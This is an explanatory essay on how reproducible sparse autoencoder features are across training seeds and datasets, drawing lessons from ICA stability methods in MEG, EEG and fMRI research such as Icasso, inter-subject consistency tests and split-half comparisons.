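# Reproducibility of learned interpretability features across seeds and datasets

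## What a learned feature is and how two dictionaries are compared

A neural network processes its input in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one) or image patch. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from these numbers. One of their standard tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large set. Researchers label features with descriptions such as "adverbs of frequency", search among them for signs of unsafe behaviour, and sometimes weaken or strengthen one to change what the network does.

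The features an SAE learns depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting weights, and for the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Brain-imaging researchers had found the same problem years earlier with a related method, independent component analysis (ICA), and some began repeating the analysis many times and clustering the results. A figure like 30% depends on how a feature is defined and when two features count as the same.

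### From activations to features

An activation is a vector x of n numbers that the model produces at one layer for one token. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model used in many of these experiments, n is 768. The individual entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds in unrelated contexts. SAEs are based on the guess that x is roughly a sum of a few directions from a set of m directions, where m is much larger than n.

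An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation into a code:

z = σ(Ex + e)

E is a matrix with one row per feature, e is a list of m offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The code z is therefore a list of m coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and each one gives the strength of one feature on this input. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = Dz + d

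D is the dictionary, its column i is the direction of feature i, and d is another offset. If only features 7 and 40 are active, with coefficients 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction is twice column 7 plus half of column 40 plus d. A feature therefore consists of a direction, given by D, and a rule for when it is active, given by the encoder. Two features can match in one of these and differ in the other.

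Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. There is a tradeoff between the two, because with a dictionary of fixed size, fewer active features usually mean a worse reconstruction. Neither term measures whether a direction represents anything that the network itself uses.

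SAE variants differ mainly in σ and S, that is, in how they keep the code sparse.

- The older ReLU version sets negative coefficients to zero and uses the sum of the coefficients as the penalty (an L1 penalty), which also shrinks the coefficients that ought to be large.
- TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for each activation and needs no penalty; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.
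- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the limit to a whole batch, so that one activation can use more features than another.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each feature, sets coefficients below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

### The older method

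ICA belongs to the same family. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain it with two people who talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to get the voices back without knowing the weights. In matrix form,

x = As

where x holds the recordings, s the sources and A the unknown weights. The columns of A play the part of an SAE's dictionary and s plays the part of its code.

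When A and s are both unknown, the equation alone has infinitely many solutions. ICA narrows them down by assuming that the sources are statistically independent and not Gaussian (bell-shaped). A sum of independent signals tends to look more Gaussian than the individual signals, so the directions along which the data look least Gaussian are good candidates for the original sources. If the sources were Gaussian, any rotation of the right answer would fit the data equally well, and no algorithm could tell which rotation was correct.

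Hyvärinen (2013) states the resulting guarantee in a later review, *Independent component analysis*. If the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, and A is square and invertible, then the data determine A and s up to the order, sign and scale of the components. This property is called identifiability, but it does not guarantee that an algorithm will find the ideal solution. The usual algorithms start from a random point and improve step by step, and they can get stuck in a poor solution even when the data are perfect.

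When A is square, ICA has as many components as recorded signals, which is its main difference from an SAE. On GPT-2 Small, ordinary ICA can return at most 768 components, while Paulo and Belrose gave their SAEs 36 features for every dimension. With more directions than dimensions, one activation can have several exact descriptions. For example, in a plane with the directions east, north and north-east, the point one step east and one step north can be described as east plus north or as about 1.41 steps north-east. A sparsity penalty favours the second description, but a real dictionary has tens of thousands of directions and the choice is rarely so clear. The ICA guarantee for square A does not cover dictionaries with more directions than dimensions.

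Researchers still use ICA on language models. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted it to a million activations per layer in three models and found it competitive with public SAEs at sparse probing, a test of how well a few features predict a known concept. On raw activations from GPT-2 Small, the algorithm met the strict convergence test in only 2 of 12 layers. After rescaling the activations and allowing a small part of the solution to remain unconverged, they accepted the fits in 10 layers.

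### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the features is arbitrary, so two runs can't be compared by matching feature 12 of one to feature 12 of the other. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling the rows of E and the columns of D in the same way doesn't change what the SAE computes. Scale is also arbitrary, since doubling a direction and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The usual remedy is to hold every column of D to length 1. With an L1 penalty, this also prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions. In ICA the sign is arbitrary as well, because flipping the signs of a source and its column together leaves x unchanged. Most SAEs allow only coefficients of zero or more, which fixes the sign.

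The standard yardstick for two directions u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors and is 1 when their directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Researchers take the absolute value for ICA components because the sign has no meaning. For SAE directions, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps the sign, while *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) drops it. Keeping the sign seems safer because a direction and its opposite are active on different inputs, and trained dictionaries often contain both. Taking the absolute value may therefore count two opposed features as one.

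Once they have a similarity for every pair, researchers commonly match features in one of two ways. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature in dictionary A the most similar feature in dictionary B, even if another feature in A already has that match. The average of these similarities is the mean maximum cosine. One-to-one matching gives every feature in A a different partner in B and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds that pairing without trying every possibility, which would be impractical for 32,768 features.

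A small invented case shows how the two can disagree.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs A1 with B1 (0.95), A2 also with B1 (0.80), and A3 with B3 (0.30). The average similarity is 0.68, and B2 is unmatched. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once. Pairing B1 with A2 would leave A1 with a similarity of at most 0.20, so the highest total comes from pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 (0.60), and A3 with B3, which gives an average of 0.62. If a feature counts as shared when its similarity is at least 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching gives two shared features and one-to-one matching gives one.

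The nearest-neighbour score also depends on which dictionary one starts from. Matching each feature in B to its closest feature in A gives similarities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, which average 0.62, and only one feature passes the threshold. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* deals with this by averaging the scores from the two directions, which would give 0.65 here.

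Which rule is better depends on the question. If dictionary A splits one of dictionary B's features into two, A2 still has a close relative in B, and someone interested in A2 will want to know that. Someone asking whether the two runs produced the same list will want the stricter one-to-one count. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, chose nearest neighbours because they wanted a score for each feature that takes little compute, while Paulo and Belrose consider one-to-one matching more principled. On real dictionaries, the choice has mattered less than the example suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules and found that 97.8% of the features that passed under either rule passed under both. Paulo and Belrose likewise found the shared fraction almost unchanged.

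The threshold deserves at least as much scrutiny as the matching rule. Most of these papers use a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows matched directions to be about 46 degrees apart. At that angle, only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. The threshold also determines whether the choice of matching rule affects the result. In the example, both rules would find two shared features at a threshold of 0.55 and one at 0.9.

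Some studies require more than a similar direction. Paulo and Belrose match features twice, once by decoder directions and once by encoder rows, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Researchers can also match features by the inputs on which they are active. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) recorded the average strength of every feature on each of 50,000 images and matched dictionaries on those records. This produced the same ranking of training methods by consistency as matching by decoder directions. The result supports using either matching to compare methods, but two matchings can produce the same ranking and still give a particular feature different partners.

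Some learned features are dead, meaning they never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features died without preventive measures, and that 7% were dead in their largest SAE even with such measures. There is little reason to expect a dead feature to match anything, so a score that includes them can understate how well the working features agree.

### What differs between two runs

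Two runs can differ in their starting weights, the order of their data, the sample they train on from one source (such as two separate stretches of the same web crawl), or the source itself (such as web text or computer code). The word "seed" covers the first difference and often the second, and papers do not always make clear which. Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights and kept the data and their order identical, so their 30% comes from the narrowest of the four changes.

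Researchers who use ICA have long made a similar distinction. Hyvärinen separates computational reliability, tested by restarting the algorithm from many initial points, from statistical reliability, tested by resampling the data or analysing separate datasets. A component can pass the first test and fail the second, because the best description of one recording, even if found from every starting point, may still reflect chance patterns in that recording.

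A stability score measures stability only under the changes the experimenter made, and an unnoticed constant can inflate it. For example, another group had good results matching features across neighbouring layers with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the good results probably depended on this. Comparisons can also mislead when several things change at once. Paulo and Belrose's own SAEs for Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama used different training texts and dictionary sizes, so differences in overlap between these models can't be attributed to the model alone.

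### Stability and truth

A feature that comes back on every run may still be a poor guide to the network. For example, a program that ignores the data and prints the same directions every time would be perfectly stable, but its output would be worthless. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a less extreme, real example. It picks the directions along which the data vary most, and gives the same answer whenever the data are the same. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes PCA as fast and stable, but also cites benchmarks in which it did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at detecting concepts and steering a model.

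SAEs can also have the same flaw in every run. Barez and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature is inactive on inputs where it should be active because a more specific feature has taken over part of its direction. For example, a feature for words that start with S may miss the word "short" if the dictionary also has a feature for "short", which would mislead anyone who trusted the general feature's label. Training favours one active feature over two whatever the seed, so there is no reason to expect a new seed to fix the problem. A sensible label is also weak evidence that a feature matters to the network, since Gerasimov and colleagues note that automatic labelling has produced plausible explanations even for SAEs on networks with random, untrained weights. Showing that a feature matters requires an intervention such as ablation, which removes the feature's contribution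 and lets the rest of the network run.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats agreement between runs as a precondition for recovering the true concepts, because training that does not settle on one dictionary cannot reliably settle on the right one. This is hard to dispute for whole dictionaries, but it is less convincing as a reason to call a single unstable feature false. A network may have more real features than one dictionary has room for. Two runs could then each find a different subset of them, and a feature with no counterpart in the other run would be one that the other run missed.

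An auditor who searches one dictionary for a feature linked to deception and finds none has learned little, because a dictionary trained with another seed might contain one. Paulo and Belrose found that features with no match in the other dictionary were often interpretable, and concluded that a single run probably misses a number of interpretable features. This weakens the hope, which they set out to test, that researchers could list every feature in a model and use the list to show that the model will never lie.

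Ablating a feature subtracts its direction, multiplied by its coefficient, from the activation. A counterpart in the other dictionary with a cosine of 0.7 has a noticeably different direction, and its encoder may make it active on different tokens, so ablating it may not have the same effect on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes that studies report both how many matched pairs reach a high cosine and how many pass a test of the edit's effect on the network's output.

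## Icasso: clustering repeated analyses of one brain recording

A run of ICA on a brain recording returns as many components as the user asks for, but the output doesn't show which are reliable. Most ICA algorithms also give different components each time they are run. To address this, Himberg and Hyvärinen (2003), in *ICASSO*, released Icasso, a software package that runs ICA many times, pools all the components and groups near-identical ones. Components that appear in almost every run form tight groups, and those that appear by chance lie apart from the rest.

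Himberg and Hyvärinen object to the simpler method of scoring each run as a whole and keeping the best one, because such a score gives no information about the reliability of any single component. The same objection applies to picking one SAE out of several by its reconstruction error.

### Two kinds of unreliability

Himberg and Hyvärinen distinguish computational from statistical reliability, as Hyvärinen's later review does, but they call the computational kind algorithmic reliability. They test it by restarting the algorithm on the same data.

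Icasso tests statistical reliability by using the bootstrap to imitate new recordings. From a recording of N samples, it draws N at random with replacement, so some samples appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. It then runs ICA on many resampled copies. A component that depends on a few unusual moments will tend to change or vanish.

Real data also never fit the ICA model exactly, so several different solutions may score equally well. In that case, they write, the components are "simply not well-defined". Restarts will expose the disagreement, but they can't show whether the algorithm missed the best solution or whether there was no single best solution to find. A better algorithm would help only with the first problem. Comparing the final scores of the runs that disagree would give some indication, since equal scores suggest that no single solution is best. The same ambiguity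 affects every SAE experiment that changes only the seed.

Icasso can change the starting point, the data or both. Changing both is the most demanding test, but the user can't tell which change caused a low result without also testing one of them alone.

On recordings of this kind, a bootstrap that draws single samples probably understates how much a new recording would differ. Himberg and Hyvärinen's test data contain about 150 samples per second, after a filter removed everything faster than 45 cycles per second, so neighbouring samples are very similar. When the bootstrap leaves one out, a near copy usually remains. *RELICA* (Artoni, Menicucci and colleagues, 2014), a later method for electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG), draws whole trials of the experiment instead. This still reuses one session from one person, and significance tests across people came from other work.

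### From repeated runs to clusters

Suppose ICA runs M times and returns n components each time. Icasso then has nM estimates to sort. It compares two estimates by the correlation r between their source signals over the whole recording and takes the absolute value, because the sign of an ICA component is arbitrary:

σᵢⱼ = |rᵢⱼ|

This measures whether two components are active at the same moments, so it is more like matching SAE features by activity than by decoder direction.

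The comparison is cheap because ICA is linear. Each run produces a matrix W that turns the recording into sources, s = Wx. If Ŵ stacks the matrices from all the runs and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, then

R = ŴΣŴᵀ

contains every correlation at once (provided each source has a variance of 1), and nobody has to compute the source signals. SAEs offer no such shortcut. Their encoders are not linear, so correlating the activity of two features means running both encoders on a large sample of activations.

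Icasso next converts similarity into distance, 1 − σ. Each estimate starts as its own cluster. The program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, a rule called average linkage, until one cluster is left. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at a given level leaves L clusters. Himberg and Hyvärinen preferred average linkage to single linkage, which uses only the closest pair of members and is reputed to be sensitive to noise. They also tried complete linkage, which uses the most distant pair, but it began to join clusters inconsistently when L was smaller than the number of dimensions in the data.

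A cluster may contain two estimates from one run and none from another. Artoni and colleagues treated two estimates from the same run in one cluster as a sign that the run had failed to converge, and excluded such runs. This is reasonable, but it makes the remaining runs look more consistent, so a reader needs to know how many runs the researchers excluded.

Icasso returns the centrotype of each cluster, which is the estimate with the greatest total similarity to the other members. The centrotype is a component that one of the runs produced, whereas an average of the cluster might match none of them. Himberg and Hyvärinen argue that a set of centrotypes is better than the set from any single run, although they did not test this on data with known sources. Centrotypes are usually slightly correlated because they come from different runs, whereas components from a single run are uncorrelated.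 According to the *Icasso documentation*, users who need uncorrelated components have to decorrelate the centrotypes themselves.

### The quality index

Icasso scores each cluster with a quality index, Iq. It is the average similarity inside the cluster minus the average similarity between the cluster's members and all other estimates:

Iq(Cₘ) = (1/|Cₘ|²) Σ σᵢⱼ (i and j both in Cₘ) − (1/(|Cₘ||C₋ₘ|)) Σ σᵢⱼ (i in Cₘ, j in C₋ₘ)

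Cₘ is the cluster, C₋ₘ is the set of all estimates outside it, and the bars denote the number of estimates in each. The ideal score is 1, which a cluster reaches only if its members are identical to each other and uncorrelated with all estimates outside it.

A cluster of three estimates might have a mutual similarity of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.1 to every estimate outside it. The first sum has nine terms because it includes each estimate's similarity with itself, which is always 1. The inside average is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.9)/9 = 0.93, and subtracting 0.1 gives an Iq of 0.83. If the mutual similarity is 0.4 instead, the inside average is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.4)/9 = 0.60 and Iq is 0.50.

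The self-similarities raise the scores of small clusters, especially loose ones. With 15 estimates instead of three, they make up only 15 of 225 terms. The tight cluster then scores 0.81, almost as before, while the loose one drops from 0.50 to 0.34. A single estimate would score 0.90, more than either cluster, even though only one run found it. Iq therefore means little without the number of estimates in the cluster.

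*Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* (Wei, Bao and Fan, 2022) used Icasso to compare the Iq and cluster sizes of four ICA algorithms, each with 10 to 100 random restarts. The data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. In scans of a patient who received electrical stimulation, the best median Iq was 0.98 for Infomax and 0.95 for FastICA, the algorithm for which Himberg and Hyvärinen wrote Icasso. The differences among the four algorithms were not statistically significant. The algorithms differed more clearly in cluster size. If an algorithm is perfectly consistent, every cluster contains as many estimates as there were runs. This held for all 120 Infomax clusters, but 21 of the 120 FastICA clusters had too many or too few estimates. A third algorithm, COMBI, had 48 such clusters,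 and some contained a single estimate, for which the software gave no Iq.

Wei and colleagues also found that Iq did not change significantly between 10 and 100 runs, and concluded that ten runs of Infomax were enough. Because Iq is an average, extra runs make it more precise but should not raise it. The data came from only two people, and the experiment changed only the starting point, so the result does not show how many bootstrap runs a researcher needs.

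Cluster sizes also show when the runs split into groups that disagree with each other. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) describes ICA on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents whole texts. The researchers ran ICA from eight starting points for each model and language and checked whether the runs agreed on one component of interest. For the model bge-m3 and Ukrainian text, six runs agreed, and the other two agreed only with each other. Clustering would give two tight groups here, and both could have a high Iq. Someone who had run ICA only twice could have seen perfect agreement or none, depending on which two runs they got.

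### The test on a magnetic recording of the brain

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried Icasso on about two minutes of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields around the head. The recording had 122 channels and 17,730 samples, and they first reduced the channels to 20 dimensions with PCA to suppress noise. The recording suited the test because it contained disturbances with known causes. *Comparing the Reliability of Independent Component Analysis Algorithms for Neuroimaging Time Series* (Khiara, 2022), a bachelor's thesis that reran the test, says the original experimenters created some of them deliberately, for instance by asking the subject to bite for up to 20 seconds.

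In the main test, FastICA ran 15 times from random starting points and returned 20 components each time, which gave 300 estimates. Himberg and Hyvärinen cut the tree into 20 clusters and ranked them by the quality index Iq, which fell noticeably after about the tenth cluster. They treated eleven clusters as robust and compared them with earlier findings about the recording.

| Component | Source |
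|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Eye movements |
| 3 | Heartbeat |
| 4 | Unknown |
| 5 and 6 | Muscle activity from biting |
| 7 | A digital watch |
| 8 to 11 | Unknown |

Himberg and Hyvärinen repeated the analysis several times. The first four components always ranked in the top four, and only the first two occasionally swapped places. The next seven usually stayed in the top eleven, except for the two biting components, which became less reliable, especially when FastICA used a different measure of non-Gaussianity. A component's reliability therefore depends partly on the algorithm's settings, and restarts under one setting would not have shown this.

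In Khiara's rerun, Iq ranged from 0.999 for the best cluster down to 0.669 when only the starting points changed, and about ten clusters scored close to 1. When Khiara also bootstrapped the data and left the other settings alone, the range became 0.986 to 0.544, and only two clusters were still close to 1. Khiara took this as a sign that the settings may not suit MEG data, but it seems more likely that the bootstrap exposed existing uncertainty. This is one rerun of each test on one recording, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the drop in Iq is a reason for caution about SAE studies that report stability across seeds alone.

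### Reliable components that do not come from the brain

Six of the eleven robust components had a known source, and none of the six was brain activity. They came from the eyes, the heart, the jaw muscles and a watch. These signals were really in the recording, so ICA correctly separated them, and researchers often use ICA to find and remove such disturbances. But a researcher who took reliability as evidence of a brain process would have been wrong about all six of these components.

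The other five components had no known explanation. Himberg and Hyvärinen singled out the fourth as "extremely interesting" because it appeared in every repetition and under every setting. Its high Iq was a reason to investigate it, but did not indicate what they would find. In a 2004 follow-up in *NeuroImage*, which added fMRI data, Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito again found that the components they expected were reliable. Some components without an obvious interpretation were also reliable, and the researchers recommended investigating them as possible physical or technical effects.

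Artoni and colleagues added a second test for this reason. They analysed EEG from 14 people who were doing a memory task, and many of the stable components came from the brain, but others came from eye movements or from electrical interference from the mains. Their second measure, dipolarity, asks whether a component's pattern across the scalp could come from one small patch of cortex. They fit the pattern that a single current source inside the head would produce and calculate how much of the component's pattern it explains:

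dipolarity = 100 × (1 − residual variance) %

Artoni and colleagues list three explanations for a component that is stable but has low dipolarity. It may be an artifact such as mains interference. It may be a mixture of weak sources that ICA leaves mixed in the same way on every run. It may also be part of a larger process that spans several components and does not divide naturally into single ones. The second explanation is the most troubling for anyone who relies on stability, because the repeated runs all return the same wrong answer. High dipolarity does not prove that a component comes from the brain either, since sources outside the brain can also have high dipolarity.

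Dipolarity works as a test because physics predicts what a small source in the brain should look like from outside the head. Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory for real features in a language model, so they depend more on interventions such as ablation.

### How many clusters?

The user must choose how many clusters to cut the tree into, and Himberg and Hyvärinen found no reliable way to calculate this number. The default is the number of dimensions in the data, here 20. They also tried five formulas for finding a natural number of clusters. One of them, the R-index, divides the average distance inside each cluster by the average distance to the nearest other cluster and averages these ratios, so low values are good. It was lowest at 9 clusters, with another dip at 13. A second formula gave 12, a third gave 21, and the other two gave 2 in every experiment. They concluded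 that the user should explore different cuts by eye. To help with this, Icasso draws each estimate as a point on a flat map, with similar estimates close together and an outline around each cluster.

The number of clusters matters much less for the robust components than this spread suggests. Going from 20 clusters to 13 left the eleven robust clusters intact and merged the other nine into two. Only a cut as low as 9 would merge some of the robust ones. A component that stays intact across a wide range of cuts is a safer finding than one that appears at a single setting, and researchers can check this with almost no extra computation because the tree has already been built.

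Many later users keep the default, which cuts the tree into as many clusters as there are components per run. *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* did this after bootstrapping over 1,084 people, and stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm*, a Python version of the method, does the same. *A simple and objective method for reproducible resting state network (RSN) detection* (2011) criticizes the choice of the number of clusters as subjective and replaces it with a comparison against chance.

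The cutoff for Iq is also a convention. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* cites earlier brain-imaging studies that accepted components with an Iq above 0.8. The invented cluster of 15 estimates with a mutual similarity of 0.9 would just pass. But Iq has no chance baseline, so we can't tell from Iq alone how often ICA on pure noise would produce a cluster that passes.

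### Too many features for the tree

The documentation, last updated in 2010, gives a practical limit of about 1,000 to 2,000 pooled estimates. Its example pools 750 estimates, from 50 runs with 15 components each. The bottleneck is the clustering, which requires the similarity of every pair of estimates. For 2,000 estimates, that is a matrix of 4 million entries.

A single SAE dictionary with 16,384 features is already eight times the upper limit. Fifteen such dictionaries, matching the number of runs in the MEG test, would contain 245,760 features. Their similarity matrix would have about 60 billion entries and take up about 240 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The upper limit is partly due to old software and hardware. In 2014, Artoni and colleagues already worked with up to 10,650 estimates per person, from 150 runs with 71 components each. Researchers can also avoid the full matrix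 by storing only each feature's closest few matches.

Repeating the training also takes time. In Artoni and colleagues' study, one Infomax run took 280 seconds on average, so 150 runs took nearly 12 hours per person. Training an SAE on a large language model usually takes far more compute than one such run, which helps explain why many SAE studies compare only a handful of seeds.

Applying Icasso to SAEs faces two other obstacles that faster computers would not remove. First, Icasso sets its default number of clusters from the dimension of the data, but researchers choose the size of an SAE dictionary, which can be many times larger than that dimension, so they have no equally natural place to cut the tree. Second, the components of one ICA run are uncorrelated, which keeps different clusters well apart, but the features of one SAE can be closely related, such as a feature for a general topic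 and another for a special case of it. Average linkage could merge the two into one cluster, and the centrotype would then represent only one of them. Anyone who pools features from many SAEs, as researchers later did with 96 of them on GPT-2, has to decide whether to count such related features as one or two.

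## Testing brain components across people, sessions and halves of the data

Icasso can restart ICA or resample the data, but all its runs use one recording, so their results may share that recording's chance patterns. Groppe, Makeig and Kutas (2009) warn in *Identifying reliable independent components via split-half comparisons* that rerunning ICA with only new starting points will probably overestimate reliability, because every run uses the same data. A stricter check is to run ICA separately on data from another person, another session or the other half of the recording, and see whether the same component appears.

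Two people's brains never give identical components, so researchers have to decide how similar two components must be to count as a match. Many researchers matched components by eye or picked a similarity threshold with little statistical justification. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, instead derived the threshold from the similarity expected by chance.

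### What chance similarity looks like

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's test is for spatial ICA, the usual form of ICA for fMRI. Each component is a map with a value for every voxel (a small cube of brain volume), and it comes with a time course. They compare the maps because the time courses of different people scanned without a task hardly resemble each other. They run ICA separately on each of r people, get n components per person, and calculate the correlation γ between every pair of maps from different people.

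Under the null hypothesis, components from different people are similar only by chance. This could happen because ICA fails completely and returns a random rotation of the true components, or because the people have entirely different components, each drawn independently from the same distribution of maps. That distribution has to account for the smoothness of brain maps. Neighbouring voxels tend to have similar values, so two unrelated maps correlate more strongly than two lists of random numbers would, and a test that treated the voxels as independent would find too many matches.

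Hyvärinen and Ramkumar do not try to write down this distribution of maps. They assume that the squared correlations follow a beta distribution under the null hypothesis, and fit its one free parameter to the measured correlations:

γ² ~ Beta(1/2, (ñ − 1)/2), where ñ = 1 / (average of γ²)

The squared cosine between two random directions in ñ dimensions has the same distribution, so ñ acts as an effective dimension. ñ is large for maps that look like white noise and smaller for smooth maps. The average covers all pairs of components from different people. Random rotations would change the individual correlations but not the sum of their squares, so the measured average is already the chance average and the researchers don't have to simulate rotations.

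This also sets a demanding standard for ICA. PCA usually reduces the data before ICA. If PCA finds the same 48-dimensional space in everyone, the average γ² is 1/48 even if ICA picks its directions within that space at random. The test treats this much similarity as chance, so components pass only if ICA finds matching directions inside the shared space.

### From correlations to clusters

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar keep only each component's best match in every other person, and adjust the match's p-value because it was chosen as the largest of n correlations. They control for false clusters separately from wrong members added to real clusters, because they consider a false cluster the worse error.

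To start a new cluster, a match has to pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests:

m = n · r(r − 1)/2

With 48 components from each of 10 people, m is 2,160, and a significance level of 5% becomes about 0.002%. This correction is meant to keep the probability of any false cluster below 5%.

When adding members to a cluster, the method limits the false discovery rate, defined here as the share of components added wrongly. It counts components because counting links would make errors look rarer. For example, a true cluster of 10 components has 45 links between them. If one wrong component joins through a single link, the error rate is 1 in 46 by links but 1 in 11 by components. The correction divides the significance level by r − 2, where r is the number of people, which gives about 0.6% for 10 people.

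In an invented example where ñ is 400, two of these 48-component maps need a correlation of about 0.25 to start a cluster, and a further map needs about 0.19 to join it. If the maps are smoother and ñ is 100, two maps need about 0.48 to start a cluster. A fixed threshold of 0.4 would therefore reject some significant matches when ñ is 400 and accept some nonsignificant ones when it is 100.

Each cluster grows by one component at a time and takes at most one from each person. Under single linkage, a new component only has to match one existing member, so the last to join may look little like the first. Complete linkage requires a significant match with every member. In an example from Hyvärinen's *ISCTEST*, the software for the test, a cluster with the entries 5, 3, 4 and 0 contains component 5 from the first person, component 3 from the second, component 4 from the third and nothing from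 the fourth. The software also accepts several sessions from one person, or a single dataset split in two.

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar checked the error rates on 12 simulated people, some of whom shared known maps, with the allowed level for both rates set to 10%. The rate of false clusters was usually about 10% or lower, but reached 15% when the noise had heavy tails. The share of wrongly added components was always below 10%. The p-values are therefore approximate, and a result just under the threshold deserves some caution.

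### Ten people at rest

They then applied the test to ten-minute fMRI scans of 10 healthy adults at rest.

| Components per person | Level | Linkage | Clusters | Average components per cluster | Share of components in a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 5% | Single | 25 | 6.92 | 36.1% |
| 48 | 5% | Complete | 36 | 4.14 | 31.0% |
| 48 | 1% | Complete | 34 | 3.88 | 27.5% |
| 75 | 5% | Complete | 93 | 3.92 | 48.7% |
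| 25 | 5% | Complete | 18 | 4.22 | 30.4% |

With 48 components, complete linkage and a level of 5%, 149 of the 480 components joined a cluster. Three of the clusters, each with components from five or six people, covered motor areas, auditory areas and part of the default-mode network, a well-known network in resting brains. Single linkage gave larger clusters, but some were so mixed that Hyvärinen and Ramkumar thought complete linkage might be preferable for these data. The stricter level made little difference.

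Components hardly ever appeared in more than half of the people. This may reflect real differences between brains. But Hyvärinen and Ramkumar also suggest that each run of ICA returns only some of a larger pool of possible components, so two people could share a component that ICA returns for only one of them. Rerunning ICA several times on each person would help separate the two explanations, because anatomy can't cause differences between reruns on the same person's data.

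As with Icasso, some of the consistent clusters are artifacts, and Hyvärinen and Ramkumar know of no evidence that artifacts are systematically more or less consistent than brain activity. Data from more people do not solve this problem, because blinks and heartbeats cause artifacts in everyone's recordings.

### The number of components

The share of components in clusters also depends on how many components the researcher requests. In the table, it rose from 31.0% with 48 components per person to 48.7% with 75. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar took this as a sign that 48 may be too few to find all the corresponding components.

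The average cluster still contained components from only about four of the ten people, so the higher share does not mean that more people agreed on each component. There were 93 clusters but only 75 components per person, so nobody could have contributed to all of them. Part of the increase may come from networks splitting into pieces. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar cite work by Abou-Elseoud and colleagues, who found a single default-mode network when they extracted 10 components but up to four pieces of it when they extracted 50. Whether "the default-mode network" recurs can therefore depend on the number of components extracted, even with the same brains and scans.

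Some researchers use reproducibility to choose the number of components. *The human vestibular cortex*, a study of a brain region involved in balance, used the number that gave the highest reproducibility between people. This is a reasonable way to tune ICA, but the highest value is an optimistic estimate of reproducibility because it was used to make the choice. A fair test would need data from new people.

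The same study then applied RAICAR, short for "ranking and averaging independent component analysis by reproducibility". RAICAR runs ICA many times, 30 in this study, and repeatedly matches the components whose maps correlate most strongly across runs. It ranks the matched sets by reproducibility and averages the maps and time courses in each set. The researchers used the default correlation threshold of 0.5 and included a component in the average if its correlation with the matched component from at least one other run met that threshold. At a correlation of 0.5, two maps share only a quarter of their variance, and the fixed threshold does not account for how smooth the maps are.

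*A simple and objective method for reproducible resting state network (RSN) detection* presents RAICAR-N, which adds p-values to RAICAR. The p-values can be conservative because a borderline component may miss significance when the amount of structured noise differs between runs. The researchers suggest removing gross artifacts from each scan first.

### Split-half reliability in EEG

EEG researchers have an additional reason to test components within one person. Differences in head shape and in the folds of the cortex can make the same source look different on two scalps, and can make different sources look alike. Groppe and colleagues avoid this by splitting one person's recording:

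1. Run ICA on the full recording.
2. Put the odd-numbered trials of each experimental condition in one half and the even-numbered trials in the other, and run ICA on each half.
3. Match each component from the full recording with one component from each half.
4. Call the component reliable if all three are significantly similar to each other.

Assigning alternate trials to each half of the data spreads any change in alertness across both halves. If the split had been between the first and second halves of the session, some of the disagreement could have come from the participant getting tired.

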